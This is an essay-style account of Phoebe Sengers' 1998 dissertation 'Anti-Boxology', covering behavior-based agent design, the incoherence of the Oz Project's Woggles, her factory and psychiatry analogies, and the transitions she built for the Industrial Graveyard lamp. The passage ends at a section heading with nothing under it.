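# Phoebe Sengers' "Anti-Boxology: Agent Design in Cultural Context" (1998)

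## The thesis and the two schools of AI it addressed

*Anti-Boxology: Agent Design in Cultural Context* is Phoebe Sengers' doctoral dissertation, submitted to Carnegie Mellon University in August 1998 as report CMU-CS-98-151. She wrote it for both the Computer Science Department and the Program in Literary and Cultural Theory. The dissertation is about designing agents, which are programs that people present or understand as creatures or characters acting on their own in a physical or virtual environment. Sengers argues that agents assembled from separately designed pieces seem disjointed to the people watching them, that this way of building has cultural roots, and that designers do better to think of an agent as a message to an audience.

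Sengers did the work in the Oz Project, a research group led by the computer scientist Joseph Bates that built characters for interactive stories. Bates chaired her committee and advised her with Camilla Griggers, who pressed her on theory. The other members were Jill Fain Lehman, whose views on AI differed sharply from Sengers', and Simon Penny, who built robots as art. Nobody could be sure that the combination would work, and Sengers recalls in her acknowledgements that parts of the work seemed to Bates "incomprehensible or even bizarre". By her own count, she had spent eight years on the thesis when she announced it in *AI as cultural phenomenon* (1999), a message to Nettime, a mailing list for criticism of the internet.

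The broad question of the thesis is what AI leaves out in its understanding of human experience, and whether new technology can supply what is missing. The narrow engineering question is how to combine many complex activities in a single agent without spoiling the whole. Sengers wrote that a thesis lying between two fields with almost no shared presuppositions was "likely to please no one". She invited readers to treat it as a toolbox, from which an engineer might take the programs and leave the philosophy.

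### Agents built from faculties and agents built from behaviors

Researchers in the 1990s disagreed about what counts as an agent. Strict definitions tended to exclude cats and insects or include toasters and thermometers. Sengers avoids this dispute by treating the word as a metaphor that people apply to a program when they find it helpful to think of it the way they think of living things. If being an agent depends partly on how people regard a program, then any account of how well it works must include those people. Much of her later argument depends on this point.

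"Behavior" also has a special sense in agent design, where it means a separately programmed unit of activity, such as "sleep" or "fight". Designers therefore speak of the behaviors a dog *has*, rather than the ways it behaves, as in ordinary English.

Classical AI models intelligence as reasoning over internal representations of the world. An early example is Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, which proceeded logically from the statement of a puzzle to its solution. Researchers in this tradition tended to build one faculty at a time, such as vision or planning, and to put off combining them into a complete agent. Shakey, a robot that engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s and early 1970s, was one of the first attempts to combine them. It repeatedly sensed its surroundings, built an internal model of them, decided what to do, and then did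 it. One cycle could take more than an hour, even in an environment that its makers had carefully prepared, which made it hard for the robot to cope with anything that moved.

Alternative AI, the opposing tradition of the 1980s and 1990s, builds agents from behaviors that tie perception directly to action. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was among its first and most vocal advocates. In Sengers' account, he thought it arrogant to divide an agent into internal faculties when nobody knew what the right faculties were, and proposed dividing it into observable behaviors instead. In his subsumption architecture, a designer starts with the simplest behavior, gets it working in the real world, and then builds the next one on top. Avoiding objects might come first and wandering second. All the behaviors run at once. A higher one can override a lower one by blocking its output or feeding it false input,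 but mostly each does its own sensing and affects the others only through its actions in the world.

Brooks typically built robot insects, such as the six-legged Genghis. They had very little intelligence by classical standards, but they could walk rapidly around an office. This was an achievement at the time, because classical programs played chess well but handled vision, navigation and everyday routine badly. Brooks titled one of his position papers *Elephants Don't Play Chess*.

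The two labels name tendencies, and Sengers says that few systems belong purely to either school. She mentions Homer, a simulated submarine with a classical design that was still a complete agent, able to take orders and move around under the sea. The schools differ in where they expect to find intelligence. The classical school places it mainly in problem-solving, supported by perception and movement, while the alternative school places it in a body's interactions with its surroundings, which may include problem-solving.

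### Critical technical practice

Scholars in the cultural study of science treat scientific work as part of the culture around it, much as literary critics treat a novel. They look for the metaphors and unstated assumptions that scientists bring to their work, and for the work's effects on life outside science. Few AI researchers could use these findings, which were written in unfamiliar terms and seldom addressed what to build next.

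Philip Agre, who trained in AI at MIT, wanted the criticism to happen inside the laboratory. He called this critical technical practice, meaning technical work that includes examining its own assumptions and metaphors. He reasoned that AI researchers inherit ideas from philosophy, usually without noticing, and try to build machines from them. If the ideas contain a tension, the machines eventually run into a problem that more engineering of the same kind will not solve. Agre thought researchers should treat such an impasse as a clue and trace it back to the idea that produced it.

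Sengers could point to others who had worked in this spirit. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studied AI researchers, noticed that their notion of planning drew on Western habits such as working out a route in advance. Using Micronesian practice as a contrast, she proposed "situated action", in which an agent decides what to do as it goes, based on the circumstances. Terry Winograd, a prominent AI researcher, gave up on the field after reading Heidegger with the economist Fernando Flores. The two concluded that computers would always be rigid and literal. They then looked for a setting where rigidity might be useful, and came up with a program for recording who in a workplace had agreed to do what. In both cases the criticism led to a different kind of machine or a different plan for one, and Sengers set herself the same standard.

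### The person inside the architecture

Cultural theorists use "subjectivity" to mean a model of what it is to be a person and to have experience. Sengers argues that every agent architecture, the general plan of an agent's parts and how they connect, contains a theory of subjectivity, whether or not its designer intended one.

Sengers' main classical example is Newell. At what he called the "knowledge level", an agent consists of a set of actions, a set of goals and a body, and its one governing law is that it selects actions to attain its goals. Newell meant this to describe people as well as computers. Sengers argues that if rationality is part of the definition, a person who acts irrationally, as people often do, is a defective agent. The theorist can avoid this conclusion only by redescribing the person as rational but with mistaken knowledge or perverse goals, so that someone bent on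 self-harm counts as pursuing it efficiently. She finds the same outlook in Soar, Newell's architecture for agents that increase their knowledge through a kind of inner argument. Most models built in Soar leave out perception and emotion, though she notes exceptions.

Cultural theorists call the human counterpart rational subjectivity and trace it to Descartes, who inferred his own existence from the fact that he was thinking. On this view, the mind is separate from the body, and reasoning without emotion is the part of experience that matters.

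The subsumption architecture has a different counterpart in cultural theory. In this architecture, an agent's behavior emerges from loosely connected systems that compete to control parts of its body in response to what they sense. Cultural theorists also describe a person of this kind, who is social, emotional and bodily, partly defined by a situation, and driven by impulses that work with and against one another. They call this model "schizophrenic" subjectivity, a name that came to them through the anti-psychiatrists of the 1960s, who regarded patients' mental processes as more extreme versions of what goes on in everyone. The word in this use is part of a theory about people in general, not a diagnosis. The model appealed to theorists partly for political reasons, since the rational model had long served to deny full humanity to people whom others classed as irrational, including women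 and black people. Sengers also uses "schizophrenic" in a separate, technical sense for a fault in a program, the visible incoherence of an agent whose behaviors are poorly integrated.

### What the resemblance supports

A modest version of the argument holds up well. An engineer has to decide what an agent is, because the agent will lack anything the program does not specify. This includes deciding whether it needs a model of the world, a body, or a central place for making decisions. To show humanist readers this, Sengers presents two tongue-in-cheek diagrams of her own, one inspired by Kant and one by Freud, then prints an empty box and asks them to draw an agent in it. Agent builders also openly drew on living things. Newell intended his theory to cover people, and Brooks wrote that real biological systems are "a mess of many mechanisms". Brooks did not claim that his robots copied structures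 in the mind, but he plainly based their design on a view of what animals are like.

The likeness between these designs and cultural models of the self does not establish that culture *caused* the designs. Engineers had sufficient technical reasons for them. Shakey's slowness was a good reason to drop the central model, and programmers divide large programs into parts because they cannot otherwise write or debug them, as Sengers herself insists. The categories are also so broad that almost any architecture will resemble either the unified, rational person or the embodied, divided one, so a match is not very surprising. The likeness could also come from a shared source. Sengers names biology, neurology and Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as many simple parts as Brooks's sources, and none of these requires him to have absorbed a cultural model of the fragmented self.

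Records of what researchers read and borrowed would be better evidence of influence, and they exist for one part of alternative AI. Agre and his fellow student David Chapman drew on Suchman and on ethnomethodology, the sociological study of how people manage everyday activity, when they developed Pengi, a program that played a video game by choosing afresh at every moment what to do. They wrote that an embodied agent "must lead a life, not solve problems". Pengi shows that a theory of the person with known sources outside engineering can shape a working program, but for subsumption Sengers has only the parallel.

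Sengers makes her claim more strongly in some places than in others. Her boldest statement is in an earlier essay, *Fabricated Subjects* (1996), which called schizophrenia "the ego-crisis of the cyborg" and described the autonomous agent as a product of the techniques of mass production. The thesis is more cautious. In the first chapter, Sengers writes that AI researchers are human beings informed by the society they live in, a true but modest claim. She calls the argument of her long historical chapter "largely metaphorical" and tells technical readers who doubt it that they can treat its conclusion as a heuristic to try out in AI. In the final chapter, she again makes a stronger claim, that the similarities between incoherent agents and the "schizophrenia" of cultural theory "are not a coincidence", because AI inherited its methods from industrial culture.

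A few pages later, Sengers says she probably could have built her own system without cultural studies, but most likely wouldn't have. She had been trying to repair incoherent agents for years, and each proposal repeated the failure it was supposed to fix. Comparing AI with the assembly line made her question how she had posed the problem. This is credible testimony about how one researcher came to an idea, and it supports the heuristic claim that cultural analysis can show an engineer an assumption she had stopped seeing. The historical claim would need a kind of evidence that the thesis mostly does not supply.

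### Boxology

The title comes from a joke by the agent researchers Paolo Petta and Robert Trappl, who made fun of "boxology", the habit of explaining or building things as tidy black boxes with little interaction. Sengers used the word more seriously, arguing that people who want their boxes to account for everything important end up ignoring or devaluing whatever does not fit, which is very often individual human experience. She included this passage, headed "The Anti-Boxological Manifesto", in the excerpt she sent to Nettime.

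Sengers opposes boxes at three levels, one of which is the boundary between disciplines. She refuses to sort her material into technical work and cultural commentary. She takes from AI the belief that building a thing teaches lessons that are hard to learn by thinking about it, and from cultural studies the belief that no single way of knowing fully explains the life of a person or an animal.

At the level of method, the box is the one around the agent. Alternative AI had already put the agent back into its physical environment. Sengers wants to add the people who design it, those who watch and judge it, and even those who pay for it. She calls this approach socially situated AI. Her own funders included the Office of Naval Research, and she writes that she tried to keep the military money from altering the work and thinks she succeeded.

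The remaining boxes are the parts inside the agent. Sengers adds transitions, which are behaviors that link two other behaviors so that the change between them makes sense to a viewer. Whether a transition helps an audience follow what the agent is doing does not depend on the history of industry being right. She keeps separate behaviors because she thinks nobody could write a large agent without them.

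## The Woggles, the factory and the psychiatric hospital: the case against separate modules

In 1992, thirteen faculty members, students and staff at Carnegie Mellon, including Sengers, built an animated world called *Edge of Intention*. It had three creatures called Woggles. Each was an ellipsoid with eyes, and could jump, slide and change shape. Wolf was aggressive, Shrimp was meek and friendly, and Bear protected the others. A visitor could join them by steering a fourth Woggle with a mouse. Bates, Altucher and colleagues wrote in their artists' statement for the exhibit, also titled *Edge of Intention*, that aggressive visitors would generally provoke fear, anger or sadness, while gentle ones could make friends. The team wanted people to see feelings and wishes in the creatures, so how the Woggles looked from outside mattered a great deal.

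The Woggles ran on Hap, an architecture for building characters. Its lead designer was Bryan Loyall, a student in the Oz Project. An author working in Hap gives an agent a set of named goals and writes one or more recipes for each. Loyall and Bates (1993), in *Real-time Control of Animated Broad Agents*, gave the example of teasing, which might consist of going to another Woggle, greeting it and running away. Each recipe has conditions, and Hap abandons the recipe when they no longer hold. Several goals can be active at once. The author also lists pairs of goals that must not run together, such as sleeping and moving around, and Hap suspends the less urgent of the two. The Woggles had an average of 49 such pairs each.

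Loyall and Bates traced about one second of this process in Bear. Bear is jumping toward a hill to watch the others when the visitor's Woggle slides up to Shrimp's face and puffs itself up. A part of Bear's program that monitors for threats detects this and starts a goal of protecting Shrimp. The new goal conflicts with Bear's goal of amusing himself and has a higher priority, so Hap suspends the amusement goal. Bear is already in mid-air, so he finishes the jump and then jumps toward the fight. A viewer who has seen the threat can easily understand the change.

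### What happened when the behaviors came together

Many of the Woggles' other changes in behavior were harder to understand. The team had built sleeping, dancing, moping, fighting and follow-the-leader separately, and Sengers recalled that each was a pleasure to watch but that combining them was "a nightmare". Some Woggles tried to fight and sleep at the same time. Others changed behavior with their bodies in the wrong state, so a Woggle startled out of sleep might go through several activities with its eyes shut. Some switched so fast that nobody could tell what they were doing, or continued an activity long after they should have stopped. Others got stuck alternating between two behaviors until something around them changed drastically.

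With a deadline approaching, the team improvised a repair. They allowed each Woggle only one high-level behavior at a time. Whenever the behavior changed, they reset the body, opening the eyes, stopping any trembling and straightening the posture. They expressed personality by varying how likely each Woggle was to choose each behavior. This helped, but Sengers says the old problems still came back regularly. Wardrip-Fruin (2008) pointed out in *EP 8.4*, part of a book he was drafting online, that the team had also given up a key feature of Hap, the ability to interleave behaviors that served different high-level goals.

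### From separate behaviors to visible seams

Sengers traces the trouble to the way designers decide what an agent does. To build an artificial dog, a designer watches or imagines a real one and picks out recognizable activities, such as eating, sleeping and playing fetch. The designer then programs each activity and connects them with whatever mechanism the architecture provides. Sengers calls this division atomization, which means splitting something continuous into discrete, well-defined and largely independent parts. The term comes from neurology, where it described attempts to assign each behavior to its own small piece of the brain.

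A real dog's behavior is not divided up like this. There is no clear moment when it goes from awake to asleep, and many of its movements belong to no activity that an observer could name. "Sleeping" and "eating" are an observer's summary of what the dog does. In the artificial dog, such activities are programmed as separate units, and every movement comes from one of them. Viewers can pick out the units easily because the designer chose them to be recognizable.

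The designer then has two ways to combine the behaviors. The first is to have the agent carry out one whole behavior at a time, but viewers then see it jump from each to the next. Silas, a virtual dog that Bruce Blumberg built at MIT, had this problem. Its behaviors competed for control of its body, and the winner took over. Each behavior was clear and well made, which in Sengers' view made the jumps more obvious. To avoid lurching between poses, Silas always stood up between actions, even when going from lying down to sitting. Blumberg acknowledged that this did not look quite right.

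An agent can instead choose single actions from several behaviors, as Agre and Chapman's Pengi did. This blurs the boundaries between behaviors, but the designer made each action as part of a particular behavior, and the action may make little sense elsewhere. Agre and Chapman wrote that Pengi regularly combined its activities in useful ways they had not anticipated, and also regularly did "silly things" in situations they had not yet wired it for.

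Loyall recommended designing all of an agent's parts together instead of dividing it into modules. His *Believable Agents* (1997) includes a section on "The Hazards of Modularity" and another on making progress without modularity, for instance by copying an earlier agent and modifying it. Sengers thought this approach impractical for a large agent, because nobody could debug it. A complete Woggle had about 250 types of goal, which makes more than 31,000 possible pairs. Most pairs never cause trouble, but a programmer has to find the ones that do.

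Sengers called this a catch-22 because atomization makes the agent incoherent, but programmers can't write the agent without it. She concluded that no clever new algorithm would solve the problem and that it had no solution within the AI of her time.

### Is the incoherence inevitable?

Sengers calls the incoherence a "direct and inevitable result of atomization". Loyall attributed much of it to a bug in how Hap handled conflicts between goals. Sengers reports his view in a footnote and replies that designers who used a corrected version, including herself and their colleague Scott Neal Reilly, still had substantial problems. The bug could well account for a Woggle that fights and sleeps at once. Wardrip-Fruin accepts that possibility but treats the rapid switching and the loops as a deeper problem, which other laboratories shared. Silas and Pengi did not run on Hap, so a bug in Hap cannot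 explain their behavior. However, Sengers does not say how many of the Woggles' failures disappeared with the bug, and the Woggles are her most detailed case.

A switch between behaviors also need not look like a fault to the audience. Bear switches behaviors when rushing to protect Shrimp, and the change makes sense. Wardrip-Fruin gives the example of *The Sims*, a computer game in which players look after simulated people. A Sim may suddenly break off an activity and head for the restroom, but the player has been watching a meter run down and knows why. Sims also stay with each activity long enough that they never seem to dither. Improv, an animation system from the New York University laboratory where Wardrip-Fruin had worked, avoided abrupt changes by blending one movement into the next. Its task was easier because its characters mostly appeared in small demonstrations or followed a script.

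Sengers partly concedes the point in her fifth chapter, where she says the problem is unsolvable as long as designers look at the agent in isolation. She intends her transitions to get around this.

Viewers can even enjoy a malfunction. Because of a programming error, Shrimp occasionally banged his head on the ground. Bates, quoted by Wardrip-Fruin, reported that visitors invented psychological explanations for this, which were always wrong, and seemed to find Shrimp more alive as a result. Children who tested a later character called Otto took a software freeze for a stubborn refusal to sing. Wardrip-Fruin thinks such errors succeeded because the rest of the characters' behavior seemed ordinary, and that a character made up entirely of errors would have been a dismal failure. That is plausible, but it means the harm depends on how much incoherence there is, and no one in this debate says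 how much an audience will tolerate.

Sengers thinks incoherence matters in characters, in scientific models of animals, and in tools whose users need to follow what is going on, such as a partly autonomous robot that someone operates remotely. She accepts that it makes no difference in some other agents, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, which can jump from vacuuming to wandering around the house without cleaning any worse.

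All sides draw their evidence from watching agents rather than measuring how people respond to them. Sengers says that each architecture's faults are easiest to see on a screen or to learn by programming it. Her claim that living creatures rarely switch abruptly between activities rests on "extensive, if not entirely scientific, observation". Several thousand people had seen the Woggles by the time Loyall and Bates wrote about them, but the two had only anecdotes to suggest that the creatures were becoming believable, and they thought judging believability would always be subjective.

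In a footnote to her fifth chapter, Sengers also limits her argument to systems that people mostly design and build by hand, because a machine might learn complex behavior whose parts are deeply interrelated. She suspects that learned systems, too, would have to acquire their behavior in modular steps, but says she cannot prove it.

Other engineers also kept using hand-built modules. Bryson's *Intelligence by Design* (2001) proposed a method, based on modularity and coordination, for building agents that must choose between conflicting goals or behaviors. Better choices would not fully answer Sengers' objection, because an agent that chooses well may still baffle the people watching it. Her evidence does support the weaker claim that visible breaks are likely when designers build behaviors separately and nobody designs the transitions between them.

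### The factory

A programmer could accept this criticism and just look for a better technique. Sengers wanted to know why dividing an agent into modules had seemed so natural, and she looked for the same habit outside computing.

One place she found it was scientific management, the American engineer Frederick Taylor's system for making industrial work more efficient. Taylor's followers studied and timed workers' movements, settled on the "one best way" to do each job, and gave workers detailed instructions for every motion. Taylor expected workers to welcome the chance to produce and earn more. In Sengers' account, which relies heavily on Marxist theorists, his system greatly improved efficiency but wore out workers' bodies and made their work extremely dull. Unions objected that it ignored what skilled workers knew.

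A factory manager of this kind breaks a craft into steps and decides when each should happen, much as an agent designer breaks an animal's activity into behaviors and lists the conditions for each. In her 1996 essay, Sengers described the designer's procedure as a formula: choose something in the world to reproduce, list a finite number of its properties, write a rational procedure for each property, then put the procedures together and assume that they reproduce the original. The factory makes that assumption easier to doubt, because Taylor's instructions specified the worker's motions but left out the judgment that had connected them. A designer who has seen this happen to a craft may ask what a set of separate behaviors leaves out of the dog.

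The symptoms hardly match, though. A Woggle changes activity too often, while an assembly-line worker repeats the same motion all day. The worker suffers, but the Woggle presumably feels nothing and only confuses its viewers. Factories also produce working cars, because engineers specify how the separately made parts will fit. This suggests that the problem was agent designers' neglect of how behaviors connect, rather than division itself.

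Sengers offers one link between the factory and computing that goes beyond resemblance. The historian of science Michael Mahoney observed that software engineers argued about how to apply Taylor's principles but assumed the principles were right. But his observation applies to all software, and most modular programs do not strike anyone as troublingly incoherent. Sengers herself did not mind that her text editor switched abruptly from writing to printing.

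### The hospital

The comparison with psychiatry introduces the observer. Sengers, who had once spent a week in a psychiatric hospital, drew on the sociologist Erving Goffman and the psychiatrist R. D. Laing. In *Asylums* (1961), Goffman described how such institutions take away new arrivals' possessions, and often their names, and give them standard-issue items in return. Psychiatric staff could then use anything a patient did, felt or thought to make a diagnosis. They might treat what a patient said as a sign of illness without considering whether it was true.

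Laing's *The Divided Self* (1960) includes the case of Julie, a patient with chronic schizophrenia. He wrote that listening to her was like doing group therapy with one person. He thought of her as a collection of partial systems, each with its own limited memory and its own way of perceiving things. Sengers found this eerily similar to an agent made of separate behaviors.

Laing believed that clinical language made such patients even harder to understand, because it split them up again, into symptoms. He also thought that a psychiatrist could not observe from outside, because patients respond even to a detached manner. Laing and the colleagues who became known as anti-psychiatrists wanted doctors to study patients in the context of their lives, including their relationship with the doctor. He and Aaron Esterson published 11 case studies that took this approach. One patient believed that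 other people controlled her thoughts. Laing and Esterson found that her parents undermined every independent thought she expressed and told her they knew what she was thinking better than she did.

The factory comparison has no observer equivalent to the hospital's doctor. Sengers took from anti-psychiatry the idea that how coherent someone seems depends partly on who is looking and how. She also noted that making sense of a patient's delusions does not remove them. A designer might likewise make an agent easier to follow without changing the divisions in its code. This helps with the engineering problem because it gives the designer something to work on besides the agent's internal structure.

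The comparison between a psychiatric patient and an agent is still an analogy. Julie was a person before anyone listed her symptoms, so some of the fragmentation may have come from the list, whereas an agent's program is built from a list and really does consist of the items on it. A doctor who listens carefully may find out what a patient means, but a visitor who wonders why Shrimp is banging his head will never find a reason beyond the programming error. In *Phoebe Sengers responds in turn*, a reply to commentators, Sengers (2004) drew on anti-psychiatry and narrative psychology to warn AI researchers against assuming that they can cleanly understand life and implement it. That warning does not depend on a close likeness between patients and agents.

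### Why "schizophrenia"

Sengers' name for this incoherence, schizophrenia, comes from these comparisons. Eugen Bleuler, who introduced the term in 1911, meant a splitting within the intellect and between intellect and emotion, rather than multiple personalities. Sengers saw a rough likeness between this splitting and an agent's behaviors that do not fit together. She also cites a study in which 68 patients met the criteria for schizophrenia in one edition of the American diagnostic manual, but only 35 met those in the next. She took this as a sign that people cannot sort human behavior into neat categories, though designers attempt the same kind of sorting when they choose an agent's behaviors. Cultural theorists used the word for what industrial life does to a person's sense of being whole. Sengers hoped that a shared name would help each field learn from the others.

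Sengers was uneasy about calling the fault "schizophrenia". She described the likeness to the psychiatric condition as her "most basic, and most inaccurate" use of the word, and wrote that she did not mean to make light of patients' suffering or to suggest treatments. Her engineering argument would work just as well if she had called the fault "incoherence". The medical term helps readers keep the comparisons in mind, but they may mistake a programming fault for a model of an illness.

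Some anti-psychiatrists held that schizophrenia was only a label that families and doctors gave a person for social reasons. Sengers thought it was probably more than that, because it is more common among the relatives of people who have it, even when they grew up apart. She added that often only one of two identical twins has it, so heredity cannot be the whole explanation. Laing and Esterson's case studies do not establish what made their patients ill, but Sengers' argument did not need them to. Whatever the cause, a doctor who records only symptoms can miss what a patient is trying to say.

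## The lamp in the Industrial Graveyard: an agent built to be understood

Anti-psychiatry gave Sengers the idea of studying an agent together with the people who watch it. Agre had described how to turn such an idea into a working program. A researcher finds a metaphor that underlies a technical field, thinks of its opposite, and builds technology based on the opposite. The method uses deconstruction, the philosopher Jacques Derrida's technique for bringing out contradictions hidden in a text. Sengers illustrates the method with classical AI, which treats an agent as a mind without a body. The opposite is an agent whose body is essential to it, like Brooks's robots. Brooks built them about a decade before Agre published his method in 1997, so they show that reversing a metaphor can be productive, but not that the method works. Technology built on the opposite metaphor will also have its own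 constraints.

Sengers replaces the metaphor of the agent as an autonomous being. Lenny Foner, another agent researcher, had written that an agent needs some independence from its user, or it is "just a glorified front-end". Sengers accepts that autonomy can be a useful notion, but thinks it hides how much designers and users contribute to what an agent is. She proposes thinking of the agent as communication instead. Someone who designs an artificial cat has ideas about what the cat does and why, and the program should get those ideas across to viewers, so choosing the right action matters less than making the action and its motive clear.

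An agent can act without instructions and still be easy to follow, so communication is not strictly the opposite of autonomy. The idea of building agents to be understood came from both cultural theory and Sengers' colleagues in the Oz Project, who already designed characters around what an audience would perceive. She extended this concern to practical tools, including office robots and automated flight systems.

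### Socially situated AI

Sengers bases socially situated AI on three postulates. First, people can evaluate an agent only in relation to its environment, which includes its creators, its observers and the objects around it. Second, designers should focus on how the agent interacts with this environment rather than on the agent alone. Third, an agent is a representation that reflects its makers' culturally shaped understanding of what it means to be alive, intelligent or human. Michael Mateas, another member of the Oz Project, later compared these postulates with his own approach, Expressive AI, in *Michael Mateas responds*.

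The claim about representation applies even to robots that have no explicit model of the world. Sengers imagines a robot whose camera can produce two signals, one of which triggers a way of walking suited to carpets. The program may contain no variable called "on-carpet", but the designer must have had carpets in mind. The same is true of the activities a designer picks out for an artificial dog.

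Culture also affects what viewers accept. Sengers once saw a Fujitsu demonstration in which animated mushroom people danced in time to a user's baton. The user kept going for hours, and the mushroom people went on dancing even when they were exhausted and visibly furious. Sengers thought they should leave, but was told that in Japan this would be rude. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that the same program could seem natural to one audience and broken to another.

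The postulates also cover an agent's funding and the goals of the project that produced it, but Sengers' software deals only with the designer and the audience.

### The junkyard and its auditor

Sengers tried out her approach in the *Industrial Graveyard*, a virtual world she made by adapting the Woggles' software. Its main character is the Patient, a discarded desk lamp living in a fenced junkyard. A second character, the Overseer, is part nurse and part guard, and works for the fictional Acme Sanitation and Healthcare Maintenance Organization. The user plays an auditor who checks that the Overseer is interfering with the Patient often enough.

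A graph beside the junkyard shows how "good" the Patient is being. The program calculates this from how much the angles of the lamp's body are changing, so a completely still lamp scores best. If the Patient gets excited about exploring, its score falls and the Overseer hits it, which turns it off for a while. Later in the story, the Patient's light goes out. It shakes its head and then bangs it on the ground, trying to fix the short circuit. The harder it tries, the lower its score falls, until the Overseer kills it.

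The score measures the lamp's movements regardless of their purpose. This is Sengers' version of the psychiatric staff who treated whatever a patient did as a symptom. She also meant to parody the promise that people can do anything in a virtual world. Users can move a surveillance camera within a fenced area and order the Overseer to harass the Patient, but they can do nothing to help. The details and timing vary, but the Patient always dies. Sengers exaggerated these limits so that users would notice somebody had imposed them, and she wanted users to feel uncomfortable in their role.

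### How the Expressivator works

Sengers programmed the Overseer in Hap, the architecture used for the Woggles, and wrote the Patient in the Expressivator, her extension of Hap. To get around the catch-22 of atomization, she kept the behaviors separate in the code and tried to make them fit together in the viewer's mind.

Sengers explains the basic idea with an imaginary guard dog, Rex, who can eat, sleep, chew a bone or bark at an intruder. While Rex is barking at a burglar, his tiredness counter passes the point at which sleep becomes more important, and he immediately drops to the floor. A viewer may wonder whether he is dead or the burglar has drugged him.

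A transition would begin when Rex started to tire. The program would end the barking behavior and start another that takes him from barking to sleep. Rex would keep barking, but more slowly, and begin to droop. He would lie down, bark a few more times, yawn and fall asleep. The program would still switch behaviors twice, but each switch would come in the middle of something the dog was visibly doing, where viewers would be less likely to notice it. They could also see that Rex fell asleep because he was tired.

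To build such sequences, a designer has to consider what viewers can see. The Woggles had a behavior called "watch out for insults", which checked whether another Woggle was coming too close, but nothing in their movements showed this. In the Expressivator, the designer would add nervous glances.

The basic unit of this design is the sign, a label the program records after the lamp makes a movement that viewers should interpret in a certain way. When the lamp, called the Patient, slowly turns its head from left to right in front of a notice, the program records that it has read a line. The lamp does not actually read anything, because Sengers programmed the contents and positions of the lines in advance. A movement's meaning depends on context, so the same jump is a step when the lamp is walking and a hop when it is banging its head.

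Designers combine signs and movements into signifiers, which are behaviors they intend viewers to recognize. Low-level signifiers are simple activities such as sighing or looking around. These combine to form high-level signifiers such as exploring the world or moping by the fence.

The program keeps a record of the signs and signifiers it has shown. It adds a signifier only after enough of its signs have appeared, because viewers need to see the Patient hit its head a few times before they can tell what it is doing. Other behaviors can use the record. For example, if the Patient has just been hiding from the Overseer, it can peer at the Overseer cautiously instead of walking straight up to it.

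The Expressivator keeps a record of what the designer expects viewers to have understood. Sengers thought that a program trying to work out what a user was thinking would often be wrong, so she relied on the designer's judgment, much as a film depends on its director's. Designers can also misjudge an audience. The Woggles' builders thought a small, flat Woggle was obviously moping, but their audience did not know the code as they did. The Expressivator makes designers think about this problem, but it cannot detect when they have labeled a movement wrongly.

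Transitions also need information about other behaviors, which most behavior-based architectures restrict so that designers can add a new behavior without rewriting the rest. Sengers added a small set of meta-level controls that let a transition detect which behaviors are running or have run recently, delete one, start another, or add part of one to another. A transition can also change how a behavior is carried out, for instance by making it more energetic, or stop it from moving the body. When the Overseer hits the Patient, a transition stops all the other behaviors from moving the lamp and makes it collapse, while the part of the program that handles its fear keeps running.

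### How many transitions?

Writing a transition for every possible change would be a lot of work. Going from barking to sleep is different from waking up to bark, so *n* behaviors have *n*(*n* − 1) possible changes. That makes 90 transitions for 10 behaviors and 380 for 20.

Sengers reduced the number by grouping behaviors. The Patient has 24 signifiers, eight of them high-level. If each could follow any other, she estimated, the lamp would need just under 600 transitions. But a low-level signifier needs transitions only to others in the same group, and the high-level signifiers need transitions only among themselves. This brought the maximum down to 146. (Her totals are slightly high because she also counts each signifier as following itself.)

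Grouping helps more as an agent grows. One hundred behaviors have 9,900 possible transitions between them. Ten groups of ten have 990, with 900 within the groups and 90 between them. If the groups are the same size and there are about as many groups as behaviors in each, the number of transitions grows roughly in proportion to *n*√*n* instead of *n*².

Sengers wrote only 40 transitions, 15 between high-level signifiers and 25 between low-level ones. Some could lead from any behavior to a particular one, and some handled both an interruption and the return from it. Leaving out changes that made no sense for the character reduced the number of transitions the most. This may help less with other agents, because the Patient follows a fixed plot. A more complex version that Sengers designed but did not build would have had 27 transitions between high-level signifiers instead of 15.

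### Why smoothing was not enough

At first, Sengers used transitions to hide the breaks between behaviors. In one test, the Patient had to stop watching the Overseer and start looking around the junkyard. She mixed the two kinds of glance and gradually reduced the number directed at the Overseer. This hid the point where one behavior gave way to the other, but viewers couldn't tell why the Patient was looking at anything. Sengers wrote that the agent had gone from "randomly jumping between behaviors to randomly morphing between behaviors".

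Sengers looked for a better approach in *Luxo, Jr.* (1986), John Lasseter's short computer-animated film about two desk lamps and a ball. The lamps often stop, look at something, and then act. The pause draws attention to the change in behavior and makes it look like a decision. Sengers asked Steve Curcuru, a professional animator, to analyze the film. He thought transitions were there to show why a character's behavior changed.

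Sengers drew on narrative psychology to explain why this works. The psychologist Jerome Bruner argued that people tend to understand objects through cause and effect, but understand intentional behavior by turning it into stories. Sengers gives the example of a man who sees that a light is out and kills himself. This makes little sense until we learn that he kept a lighthouse and that a ship had run aground in the dark. With those details, we know what he was thinking.

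Many agent architectures do not provide this kind of information. Blumberg's virtual dog Silas chose behaviors by comparing numbers. The reasons for its choice were implicit in the equations, so the dog could not express them. In *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents*, a later essay on the same work, Sengers argued that agents should behave in ways people can understand as narrative. This claim is about how people make sense of behavior. Sengers later agreed with Suchman that life itself is not a story.

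Sengers therefore redesigned transitions to show why the agent was changing its behavior. She split each one into a trigger, which detects a reason for the change, and code that acts out that reason. The same reason can require different actions. If the Patient can see, it shows fear by turning to face the Overseer and cowering. If its light is out, it cannot see, so it whirls around trying to find the Overseer.

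She also simplified the behaviors themselves, because viewers missed most of their subtleties. In an early version, the Patient's fear rose whenever the Overseer was near, even if the Patient did not visibly react, so its later panic seemed to come from nowhere. Sengers changed the program so that fear rose only when the Patient visibly reacted. She admitted that making fear an effect of fearful behavior was "psychologically dubious", but it let viewers see the fear build.

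### From reading to exercise

The difference is easiest to see in a scene where the Patient reads a schedule of activities posted on the fence. The Overseer comes up behind it and sets the clock to ten, the time for exercise. Without a transition, the Patient starts exercising as soon as it detects the Overseer. This response is correct and quick, but a viewer has to guess how the Overseer, the clock and the schedule are connected.

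With a transition, the Patient glances at the Overseer and goes back to reading. It usually reacts to the Overseer with terror, so the calm glance suggests that it has not yet realized who is there. Then it jumps and looks again. It checks the clock and then the schedule, whirls around, and exercises frantically while staring at the Overseer. The Patient slows down as the Overseer leaves.

The lamp takes longer to obey, but viewers can see what it has noticed and why it responds. Sengers found that the animation's timing was slightly off and that users did not always understand every step. She still thought the scene clearly linked the exercise to the Overseer, the clock and the schedule.

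### Did viewers understand the lamp better?

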